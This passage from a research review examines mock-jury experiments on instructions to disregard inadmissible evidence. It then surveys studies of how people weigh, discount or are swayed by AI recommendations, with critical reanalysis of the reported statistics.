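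McCowan (2022), in *Moral Foundations and Prejudicial Evidence*, wrote a jury instruction based on *moral foundations theory*, which holds that people give different priority to a handful of basic values, such as purity or respect for authority. The instruction was meant to help jurors understand this so that they could stop their own values from influencing how they judged the case. She tested it on 544 people who read a sexual-assault case and 509 who read an assault case, with control groups that never saw the prejudicial evidence. In most comparisons, people's values affected their response to the evidence in the same way whichever instruction they received, and McCowan concluded that the new wording had failed.

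### Four instructions about one wiretap

Engel, Golder and Rahal compared four instructions using the same evidence. *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* appeared in the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* in January 2026, and their 2024 working paper gives the detailed figures. In the online study, 1,432 participants in the United States heard a five-minute recording about an employee accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe, with six items of evidence on each side, and each gave an individual verdict.

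The researchers had planned to test remedies for the influence of a criminal record on verdicts, but they found no such influence, so they tried more serious records. In one version, a co-worker mentioned an attempted break-in by the defendant two years earlier. In others, the defendant had stolen a customer's bag at the same workplace, or a police officer reported convictions on three property charges. Guilty verdicts ranged from 47% to 61% across five versions, compared with 56% among people who heard nothing about the defendant's past. None of the differences was statistically reliable.

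They then tried an illegal wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft. It multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 12.5, and by 17 in a version where the charge included arson. In the theft case, they added an objection that the judge upheld, followed by one of four instructions:

- a plain instruction to disregard the wiretap
- the same with a reason, that police had listened to a private conversation without a warrant and violated the defendant's constitutional rights
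- a warning that ignoring information is difficult, with a request to make an effort for the sake of a fair trial
- a bonus of $0.50 for reaching the same verdict as the majority of people who had never heard the wiretap

The table shows the published odds as percentages. It also shows the remaining influence, calculated with the formula first from the percentages and then from the logarithm of the odds.

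| What jurors experienced | Odds of a guilty verdict | Guilty verdicts | Remaining influence (percentages) | Remaining influence (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never heard the wiretap | 1.3 | 56% | | |
| Heard it, no instruction | 16.0 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Plain instruction | 4.6 | 82% | 69% | 51% |
| Constitutional reason | 4.7 | 83% | 70% | 52% |
| Bonus | 3.1 | 75% | 51% | 35% |
| Warning that it is hard | 3.0 | 75% | 49% | 33% |

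All four instructions reduced guilty verdicts, but none brought them back down to 56%. The odds of conviction remained 2.3 to 3.7 times those of the never-exposed group. These results fit Sklansky's view that such instructions work imperfectly and are hard to reconcile with the idea that they do nothing or usually backfire.

The ranking of the four instructions is much less certain. The researchers had predicted that the three longer instructions would work better than the plain one, but adding the constitutional reason didn't help. The warning did better than the plain instruction by about seven people in a group of nearly 90, a difference that could easily be chance.

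The groups also came from different rounds of recruitment. People who never heard the wiretap took part in the first round, those who heard it without an instruction in the fourth, and those who received an instruction in the fifth. People were therefore randomly assigned among the four instructions, but not between those groups and the group that never heard the wiretap. In the later rounds, the researchers recruited equal numbers from pools of Democrats and Republicans, which they had not done at first. The gap of 38 percentage points is too large for these differences in recruitment to explain, but the exact shares could be off.

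The 75% conviction rate among jurors offered the bonus doesn't show that they tried their hardest to disregard the wiretap and could not. The bonus rewarded them for matching the majority of the never-exposed group, which had voted guilty by 56% to 44%. A juror who guessed that majority correctly would have convicted, even if they would have acquitted without hearing the wiretap. If every juror had guessed correctly, the conviction rate would have been 100%. A better bonus would reward something each person can get right by disregarding the wiretap, such as an estimate close to the never-exposed group's average.

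### Half the effect or two thirds of it

The plain instruction removed less than a third of the wiretap's effect when measured in percentage points, and about half when the same verdicts are compared in log odds.

The wiretap multiplied the odds of conviction by 12.5. The plain instruction divided them by about 3.4, leaving them 3.6 times as high as without the wiretap. On the log-odds scale, which treats effects as multiplication, the instruction undid roughly half of the wiretap's effect. Near 100%, a large change in odds is a small change in percentage points. Guilty verdicts fell by only 12 points, from 94% to 82%, but the share of jurors who acquitted tripled.

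Percentages are the better measure of the effect on defendants. The wiretap led 38 more jurors in every 100 to convict, and the increase was still 26 when jurors were given the plain instruction to disregard it. Log odds come closer to measuring how much weight jurors gave the evidence, because evidence of a fixed strength multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the starting odds.

Log odds are also more sensitive than percentages to small changes in the count when few people choose one of the verdicts. Only about five people who heard the wiretap with no instruction voted to acquit. If seven had, the wiretap would have multiplied the odds of conviction by about 8.7. The share of its effect remaining after a plain instruction would then have risen from 51% to 60% when measured in log odds, but only from 69% to 73% when measured in percentages.

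The choice of scale matters little when no group is near 0% or 100%. In Kassin and Sommers's experiment, where guilty verdicts ran from 24% to 79%, an illegal recording kept 56% of its influence on one scale and 55% on the other. But AI recommendations often push agreement above 90%. In that range, a vendor could truthfully report that a warning removed half the effect, while a critic could truthfully report that more than two thirds of the affected decisions stayed the same. Anyone who publishes a figure for remaining influence should also give the raw percentages.

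### Considering the opposite

None of these instructions does much about indirect influence. The remedy that targets it most directly is *considering the opposite*, in which the person deliberately works out how the case would look if the conclusion were reversed. The probation officer would reread her notes and ask what each would suggest about a suspect whose score had been "low risk".

Engel and colleagues saw their bonus as partly a test of this, because it made jurors think about people who had not heard the wiretap. But the bonus combined the exercise with money, so it can't show the effect of the exercise alone. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested a related technique in which an assessor sets out rival explanations and weighs the evidence against each. They hoped it would counteract the tendency of expert witnesses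 to favour the side that hired them. It had no significant effect on how credible the assessors found a witness or on which evidence they selected. Nobody in that study had to disregard anything, so it is only indirect evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that a structured exercise will undo a first impression.

### A package of four remedies

In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, published online in December 2024, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara tested whether several remedies together might help a lot, even if each helps only a little. They combined suspicion and a reason with two ideas from research on persuasion. The first was *commitment*, in which jurors promise at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence. People tend to stick to what they have agreed to, which is why some car dealers get a customer to agree to buy at a low price and then raise it. The second was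 to ask jurors for *advice* to future jurors on disregarding inadmissible evidence, because consumers who have given a company advice feel closer to it and are more willing to buy from it.

The case was a bar shooting with a claim of self-defence, and the inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. In the first study, 322 people received the judge's instruction to disregard the conviction, along with one of 16 combinations of the four remedies, from none to all four. No remedy had a reliable effect by itself. When people were given a reason, that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones, the result was slightly in the wrong direction.

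Of the fifteen results, only the interaction of all four remedies was statistically significant (p = 0.03, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur 3% of the time if there were no effect). Sandberg and colleagues took this as evidence for using all four remedies together, since 60% of people who received all four voted not guilty, compared with 48% of those who received none. But each combination had only about 20 people, so the difference is two or three people. There is also a 54% chance that at least one of fifteen independent tests would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck.

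The interaction also doesn't measure what they wanted to know, because in the standard coding for this kind of design it compares people who received an even number of remedies with people who received an odd number. Zero and four are both even, so people who received all four remedies are grouped with people who received none.

The second study was a direct test of the package, with 624 new participants and all the groups needed to measure remaining influence.

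| What jurors experienced | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| Never heard of the conviction | 43.5% (70 of 161) |
| Heard of it, no objection | 44.7% (68 of 152) |
| Told to ignore it | 46.5% (72 of 155) |
| Told to ignore it, with all four remedies | 37.2% (58 of 156) |

Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the package shows early promise but that the result needs repeating before courts adopt it. The data do not support even the claim of early promise. A test of all four groups together found no reliable difference (p = 0.37). The comparison they emphasise, between the last two rows, has a p-value of 0.098 by the usual two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction. It reaches 0.049 only with a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. One peer reviewer raised this objection in the published reviews, noting that it was the only test the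 researchers had run one-tailed. The researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but this usual defence of a one-tailed test is weak in this field because explanations and admonitions have sometimes increased the use of forbidden evidence, and a one-tailed test rules out that possibility from the start.

They also write that people given the plain instruction were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that figure is the odds ratio. The conviction rate was 1.25 times as high.

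A more basic problem is that the old conviction had no measurable effect. Jurors who heard about it without objection convicted only 1.3 percentage points more often than jurors who never heard about it, so there was almost nothing for a remedy to remove. This is unsurprising, because Engel and colleagues tried five times to bias jurors by revealing a criminal record and failed each time. The formula for remaining influence divides by the 1.3 points, so it gives meaningless values of about 240% for the plain instruction and minus 500% for the package. Sandberg and colleagues count the null result for the plain instruction as further evidence that such instructions fail, but it is uninformative for the same reason.

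Inattention may also have made the results less clear. Participants spent a little over eight minutes on the second study, which had no attention checks beyond a minimum time on each page. In their comments, one participant reported having a reasonable doubt but thought the defendant guilty because the victim had died. Another voted not guilty but said they would have convicted him of second-degree murder, even though that was the charge.

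### Correcting too far

Jurors who received the package convicted about 6 percentage points less often than jurors who had never heard of the old conviction. That gap could be due to chance. If it was real, the package made jurors overcorrect for the old conviction rather than simply disregard it.

Overcorrection can happen because people must guess how much the information influenced them, and a remedy that stresses the danger of being influenced may make them guess higher. Suppose a reviewer would have rated a suspect's risk at 50 out of 100, but a high score from the AI moves her to 60. If she believes it moved her by 20, she will subtract 20 and write down 40. Her rating is still wrong by 10 points, but the error now favours the suspect.

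The clearest evidence that people can overcorrect comes from Sommers and Kassin's wiretap experiment, which included a group that never heard of the wiretap. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, those told to ignore the wiretap because it was unreliable thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than the group that never heard of it did. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also the only ones who complied selectively, ignoring an unreliable wiretap but not one that violated the defendant's rights. They may have thought guilt less likely because they inferred that a prosecutor who relies on a bad recording might not have much other evidence, rather than because they misjudged their own bias.

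Engel and colleagues' experiment contains a similar hint. When a co-worker mentioned the defendant's attempted break-in and nobody told jurors to ignore it, 53% convicted, slightly fewer than the 56% who convicted without hearing of it. When the judge warned jurors that such information is hard to ignore and asked them to make an effort, only 40% convicted. They may have been correcting for an influence the information never had. The difference between 40% and 56% is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the result needs replicating. But the same instruction worked best against the wiretap, which suggests that a warning may lower conviction rates in a similar way whether or not the evidence has raised them.

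If an organisation withdraws an AI score that had little effect on experienced officers, an urgent message about the score's dangers might distort more of their advice than the score did.

### When fewer convictions do not mean disregard

A remedy can also lower convictions without changing how people use the forbidden evidence. In Sandberg and colleagues' package, the defence lawyer told jurors that the prosecution had brought up an old conviction because its case was so weak. Only the group given the package heard this argument for acquittal, which might persuade even someone who had forgotten the old conviction.

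Instructions can shift verdicts even when there is nothing to disregard. Hougham reports that in four of the comparisons pooled by Steblay and colleagues, jurors who had heard no inadmissible evidence convicted more often if the judge gave a general instruction at the end of the trial. So a group that was never exposed to the material and heard no instruction is not quite the right baseline for a group that heard a long instruction.

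Trials can fix this by adding another comparison group that receives the same warning but never sees the information. The invented reviewers from earlier approved 40% of applications without the AI and 70% when they could freely use its recommendation to approve. Suppose that, after a stern warning about the system, reviewers who saw the recommendation approve 40% and reviewers who never saw it approve 30%. The warning has made both groups stricter, and the recommendation still adds 10 points, a third of its original effect. Without the second group, the return to 40% would look like full disregard.

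Researchers could also vary which outcome the forbidden information supports. Pickel, Engel and colleagues, and Sandberg and colleagues all used evidence against the defendant, so a remedy that merely made jurors more lenient would have looked like a success. This is easy to check with AI recommendations, because the system can recommend approving some files and rejecting others. If a remedy makes reviewers disregard the recommendations, approvals should fall in the first group and rise in the second.

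## Experiments in which people had reason to discount AI advice

Nearly all the evidence on how to help people disregard information comes from studies of mock jurors, whose task differs from reviewing AI output. A recommendation such as "high risk" sums up the evidence, which should make it harder to ignore than a single piece of testimony. But if a probation officer has the same file that the software used, she loses no facts by ignoring its score, so she may be more willing to ignore it than a juror is to ignore a confession.

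Reviewers also see many cases and may learn how often the system is wrong. This should make them rely less on a poor system and more on a good one, but only if they find out which recommendations were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot and answer those again. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Everyone in these experiments was free to weigh the chatbot's arguments. A probation officer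 may wait years to learn whether a suspect reoffended, so seeing many cases probably does little to stop an inaccurate score from influencing her.

A reviewer who departs from an AI recommendation may have to justify herself if something goes wrong, whereas jurors deliberate in private and don't have to explain their verdicts. That should push her towards following the AI, though an order to ignore it should relieve some of the pressure, because she can point to the order. Concern about appearances can also push people away from the AI's advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people with reason to care how they looked followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, although they knew the AI was right 85% of the time. By a rough calculation, the answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time. Which way a reviewer is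 pushed may depend on whether her colleagues would think worse of her for missing a warning or for relying on the AI's judgment instead of her own.

### The closest experiments

There appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigns people to three groups: one that decides without an AI recommendation, one that sees it and can use it freely, and one that sees it but is told to ignore it. The closest experiments include a group that works without the AI and give some of the other participants a reason to rely on it less. Other experiments lack either the unassisted group or the reason.

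*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people can disregard AI advice they were told to ignore. In its third experiment, 243 people recruited online classified 60 images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased, according to whether most cells were dark or light. One group worked alone. The other two saw a simulated AI's answer above each image, one of them after reading a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The group working alone also read the warning, so the warning itself cannot explain any gap between that group and the warned AI users.

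The AI gave the right answer on 50 images and the wrong answer on all ten images in which 60% of the cells were dark. The researchers then told the people who had used the AI that it was now off, and everyone classified 25 more images alone. The second experiment used the same warning and nearly the same task with 198 other people, but nobody worked alone throughout.

| Errors on the kind of image the AI got wrong | Worked alone | AI, no warning | AI, with warning |
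|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment, AI on | 4% | 35% | 32% |
| Third experiment, AI off | 6% | 24% | 15% |
| Second experiment, AI on | no such group | 30% | 17% |
| Second experiment, AI off | no such group | 28% | 14% |

The formula gives a remaining influence of 90% in the third experiment while the AI was on. The warning reduced the AI's influence much more in the second experiment. Pooling the two gives about 70%, assuming people in the second experiment would have done as well alone as people in the third did. A single run of this experiment could therefore have made the same warning look nearly useless or fairly effective.

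Participants had been warned about the AI's errors, so they had reason to discount its advice. It was still right on five images in six, so it made sense to keep using it while watching for mistakes. The mistakes were easy to see, since people working alone correctly judged 96% of the images the AI got wrong. More than 80% of the AI users in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet many followed the AI on images that they could have judged correctly themselves.

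The results with the AI off are more relevant to an organisation that withdraws a tool. Unwarned people still made four times as many errors on those images as people who had never used the AI. They also tended to repeat its mistake on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The same researchers had reported this carry-over in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), and in the newer experiments a warning beforehand reduced it. The whole task took about 13 minutes, whereas Dutch probation officers used OxRec for years. An order to ignore the score on the screen would not undo any habits of judgement they had picked up from earlier scores.

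In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two invented index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as great when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. This was another case of informed discounting, and the result would put remaining influence at about 100%. Suspicion about motives was better at reducing the influence of hearsay on mock jurors, but they had also come to doubt the hearsay itself, whereas investors may distrust a bank and still find its chatbot's arguments convincing.

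Paying people for correct answers partly offset the harm from bad AI advice. Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about visual details in films and supplied advice from an AI model that usually got them wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports accuracy of 27% without the AI, 9% with it, and 16% with both the AI and pay. Pay therefore recovered 7 of the 18 points lost, leaving 61% of the effect. Pay made people ask for advice less often. It also raised accuracy in a study of 853 people who could not choose whether to receive advice, so those who were paid must have overridden it more.

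That experiment let people decide how much weight to give the AI's advice and paid them for correct answers, whether or not they ignored the AI. Someone who thinks an AI is reliable has good reason to follow it more closely when a mistake costs her money.

### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows judges to see risk scores only with a written list of the software's limitations. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions on bail. They also did not make people better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Putting the warnings in plainer language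 made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people that the software's predictions were not very accurate.

A yes-or-no decision can hide a change of belief, as with the mock jurors' verdicts. Someone who refuses bail whenever she estimates the risk at more than 50% will still refuse it if a warning lowers her estimate from 70% to 60%.

It is also unsurprising that people got no better at spotting who would reoffend. They can respond to a general warning by trusting every score a little less, but the warning does not tell them which scores are wrong. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested informed discounting, so their result is a reason to doubt that such warnings work, but it does not show what people would do if a judge ordered them to ignore the score.

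In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, 175 students did the tissue task with an AI that made one consistent kind of mistake. Students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the images affected by that mistake, those told that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those told neither misclassified 29%. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The wording of a warning may matter more than the information in it, but the gap between the two equivalent wordings could be chance.

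Telling people that an AI has very low accuracy ought to be the most persuasive warning. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 people transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed which contestant was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and could then keep their own or switch. The researchers picked transcripts so that the AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and told half the participants how accurate it was.

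When the AI was 20% accurate, people who did not know its accuracy ended up 5 percentage points less accurate than their first guesses, while people who knew ended up as accurate as their first guesses. The researchers conclude that disclosing the AI's accuracy prevented the loss, and disclosure did reduce switching from 22% of transcripts to 14%.

Their figures also show two problems with calling this a recovery. Accuracy fell from about 31% to 26% in the uninformed group and stayed at about 25% in the informed group, so the two groups finished almost level. The gap of about 6 points before anyone saw the AI can only be due to chance, and it is larger than the effect in question. The uninformed group also had more correct guesses to lose by switching to a bad adviser's answers.

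The other problem is that accuracy can recover even if people still follow some of the AI's advice. The 20%-accurate AI did worse than random guessing among three contestants, but informed people switched to its answer on 14% of transcripts. People who never saw the AI's guess could not switch to it, so their rate is zero, and about 64% of the switching remained among informed people. Some of those switches presumably replaced guesses that were already wrong, which would not have lowered accuracy.

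The AI that was right 60% of the time raised people's accuracy by about 10 points, whether or not its accuracy was disclosed. People who were told nothing already expected an AI to be right about 60% of the time, so disclosure only confirmed their estimate. Disclosure seems to work by correcting an overestimate. Newer experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that experience can have the same effect, provided people see the right answer soon after each decision.

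### Random advice about whether to shoot

Worthless advice can strongly influence people who are free to weigh it. In an experiment at the University of California, Merced, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to identify simulated targets as enemy combatants or civilians and decide whether to use lethal force. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. According to Lab Manager's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI*, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. More humanlike robots were only slightly more persuasive than box-shaped ones.

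Participants weren't told during the task whether their choices were right, so they had little chance to discover that the advice was random. Some switching was reasonable for someone who didn't know this. Suppose a participant is right 70% of the time and believes the robot is equally good and judges independently. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so she has no reason to favor either answer. Switching two-thirds of the time suggests that people trusted the robot more than their own judgment. It does not show that they would have been unable to ignore the robot if told that its answers were random.

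*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a newer field study, found more scepticism. Participants received advice on ethical military decisions from either a robot or a human. Many doubted that a program could understand morality, and no one in the robot group described following the robot's advice blindly. However, these are people's own accounts of what influenced them, and the mock-jury experiments give reason to distrust such accounts. People may also defer to a machine about what is in a picture but still reject its advice on right and wrong.

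### How far experts move towards the advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves each person:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose an officer puts a suspect's risk at 40 out of 100, sees an AI score of 70, and settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the AI's score, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 40 and 1 if she adopted the AI's score. If she dropped to 30, perhaps because she found the score absurd, the weight would be −0.33. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's score.

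Someone who averages her estimate with that of an equally good, independent adviser gives the advice a weight of 0.5, which is usually wise. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The right weight is 0 only when someone has told her to ignore the advice, and even then she may change her mind for other reasons when she looks at a file a second time.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years' experience, gave to an AI's estimates. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with a real AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The mean weight they gave the AI was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. More experienced specialists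 gave the AI less weight.

The AI cut the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But it slightly worsened judgements of whether an image had at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum a laboratory test on the tissue may need. In 38 of 560 assessments, a specialist who had been right about this threshold alone followed the AI to a wrong answer, while in 29 a specialist who had been wrong switched to the right one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth, by 28 points on average compared with 19 without time pressure.

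The figure of 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues divided the distance a specialist moved by that distance plus the distance left between her answer and the AI's, to keep every value between 0 and 1. This version ignores direction, so the officer who dropped from 40 to 30 when the AI's answer was 70 would score 0.2, as though she had moved towards it. No group did the task twice without the AI, so ordinary inconsistency between two looks at the same image also counts as reliance.

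Their second analysis does take direction into account. It predicted each final estimate from the specialist's own first estimate and the AI's, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. Even without the AI, specialists who looked again would often move closer to its figure when that figure was right, because they were trying to estimate the same true value. That can't explain why their estimates still moved toward the AI's figure, though less strongly, when it was poor. The researchers say that the specialists could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions, but nobody had asked the specialists to disregard them. The specialists were free to weigh the advice as they chose, and had no reliable way of knowing which suggestions were inaccurate.

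### Choices the advice did not name

Doctors can reject a recommendation and still choose differently because of it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians four to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They saw AI advice on every case except one chosen at random, so the researchers could compare choices made after seeing advice with choices made without ever seeing it. A panel of five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

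Some physicians saw a single treatment recommended by an AI. Always following the recommendation would have produced the best choice only 32% of the time. The physicians made the best choice 56% of the time, compared with 47% without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. They chose the exact plan the AI recommended in 27% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose that plan in 8%.

The researchers then looked at plans one step away from the recommendation, such as the same drug dose with a little more fluid. When the advice was poor, physicians chose one of these neighbouring plans 39% of the time, up from 26% without advice. When the advice was good, they chose one 21% of the time, down from 49% without advice, because more of them took the recommended plan itself. The increase under poor advice could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the effects of poor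 and good advice is much too large to be. When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were also far more likely than distant ones to be the best choice. The physicians seem to have used bad recommendations as starting points and improved them.

A hospital that counted only exact matches would record 73% of these decisions as departures from the AI, and would miss any influence the AI had on physicians who chose a similar plan. That influence was welcome here because the physicians were free to weigh the advice and did so well. It would be a problem if the hospital had withdrawn the system and told them to ignore it, since a physician could avoid the recommended plan, believe she had obeyed, and still choose something close to it.

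Other physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid. Even when the list was poor and included some good treatments, they avoided the listed treatments, choosing them 4% of the time compared with 16% without advice. Physicians who saw this list made significantly worse decisions than those who saw one recommendation. So advice that leaves more of the choice to the doctor does not necessarily make her judgement more independent.

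A few physicians wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient. One felt that somebody was watching and judging the decision, which suggests that even an anonymous experiment can create some of the pressure reviewers feel at work.

### People who check AI-generated labels

Many companies have an AI suggest labels for data and pay people to check them. Developers then use the checked labels to train and evaluate other AI systems, so mistakes the checkers miss can spread. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied 2,784 people doing this work. For each of ten tables from company reports, participants judged whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. The researchers had planted the errors.

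When they rejected a figure, half the annotators had to type in the correct one, while the other half only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. An organisation that makes reviewers justify each departure from the AI should therefore expect fewer departures, but the drop doesn't show that reviewers have become less accurate.

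The first three AI figures were all correct for some annotators and all wrong for others, but this made no detectable difference to how they handled the next seven. The annotators had to spot the early errors themselves, so the result fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people learn little about an AI's reliability without feedback. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators did not help either. The film experiment suggests that pay can make people override bad advice, but these annotators may already have been trying hard, or may have thought they had little chance of winning the bonus.

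The researchers had measured attitudes to AI a week earlier in under half of the sample. Among these people, those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between people could be responsible. Annotators caught 82% of mistyped figures but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules.

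Nobody in the experiment extracted the figures without an AI suggestion, so it cannot show how many of the missed errors the AI caused. Someone who misunderstood the rules might have picked the same wrong figure unaided. Annotators were free to decide how much weight to give each suggestion. The experiment could hardly have told them to ignore the suggestions, because their job was to check them. A developer who wants labels free of the AI's influence needs some from people who never saw its suggestions. Agreement between several checkers is no substitute, since the same suggestion may have misled all of them.

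### Noticing the influence

People can notice an AI's influence and still move towards its recommendation. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks for which several rankings were defensible, and decided beforehand which ranking the AI would argue for. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to the person's background and values, while its recommendation and evidence stayed the same.

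Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. People who received tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy than other participants did, so a survey of trust would have missed the change.

Participants in this experiment were free to weigh the AI's advice as they saw fit, and nobody had asked them to resist it. Some may have noticed its influence and seen nothing wrong with it, which would be reasonable when no ranking was clearly right. The experiment therefore does not show that people who want to resist an AI's influence will fail. It is still evidence against relying on reviewers' awareness as a safeguard, because people who notice an influence may not want to correct for it.

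People who started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. This is partly because someone who starts with the opposite ranking has further to move. But they had all committed to a ranking before the AI presented its argument, and neither that commitment nor their doubts about the advice stopped them from moving.

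## Experiments that change when the reviewer sees the AI output

All the remedies described so far leave the reviewer to resist an output that she can see or has just seen. An organisation can instead control her exposure, by deciding when she sees the AI's output or whether she sees it at all. For a probation officer with a risk score, there are four main designs:

- Output from the start. The officer opens the file with the score beside it, reads the file and decides.
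- Output after a recorded first judgement. She reads the file without the score and enters a judgement, which the software saves. Then the score appears, and she keeps or changes her judgement.
- Output on request. She reads the file and sees the score only if she clicks for it.
- A second reviewer who never sees the output. One officer works with the score. Another gets the same file without the score, and without anything the first officer wrote after seeing it. If the two disagree, a third person decides.

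Only the last design guarantees that the score on a file cannot affect the officer's final judgement of that file. In the second design, the officer first judges the file without the score but may change that judgement once the score appears.

### Forensic examiners and settlement judges

Some professions already control what their members see because they don't trust them to disregard it. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear prints. Those prints influenced the examiners indirectly, by leading them to read matching details into blurred parts of the print from Madrid.

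In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The examiners believed the prints were the ones from the Mayfield error, and four of the five changed their conclusion. The sample was very small, but each examiner's earlier judgement served as the baseline.

Forensic scientists developed *linear sequential unmasking* to prevent this kind of error. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and records its features, and how confident she is about them, before she sees the suspect's sample. She may revise her analysis afterwards, but only within limits and with a record of the change. She may never need to learn some facts, such as whether the suspect has confessed.

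Courts do something similar by separating roles. Settlement demands swayed the experienced judges in the earlier experiments, and many American courts hold settlement talks before a judge who will not try the case. Federal law also requires a judge to withdraw from a case (*recusal*) when she has personal knowledge of disputed facts, but courts generally don't apply this rule to what she learns while handling the case. A judge who excludes a confession therefore usually stays on the case.

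### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people worked without the AI, some saw its suggestion at once, and others had to click to see it, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

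When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time working alone, 8% when they saw the suggestion at once, and 27% across the three delaying designs. By the formula for remaining influence, with these designs in place of the instruction, 54% of the AI's harmful effect remained. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three designs, so deciding first may be no better than waiting half a minute.

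The University of Deusto group that ran the tissue experiments in the previous section looked more closely at people who judge before seeing the AI output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people from Spain judge three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

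One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

| Accurate answers when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI's rating off the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

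The first row compares people who had not yet seen the wrong rating with people who had, so it measures the AI's influence. The second row shows whether judging first protected people from that influence, and the difference in that row could easily be due to chance. People who judged first were 66% accurate before they saw the AI's rating and 43% accurate after. By the formula, about 72% of the AI's influence remained. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31% of those who judged first gave accurate final answers on all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI first.

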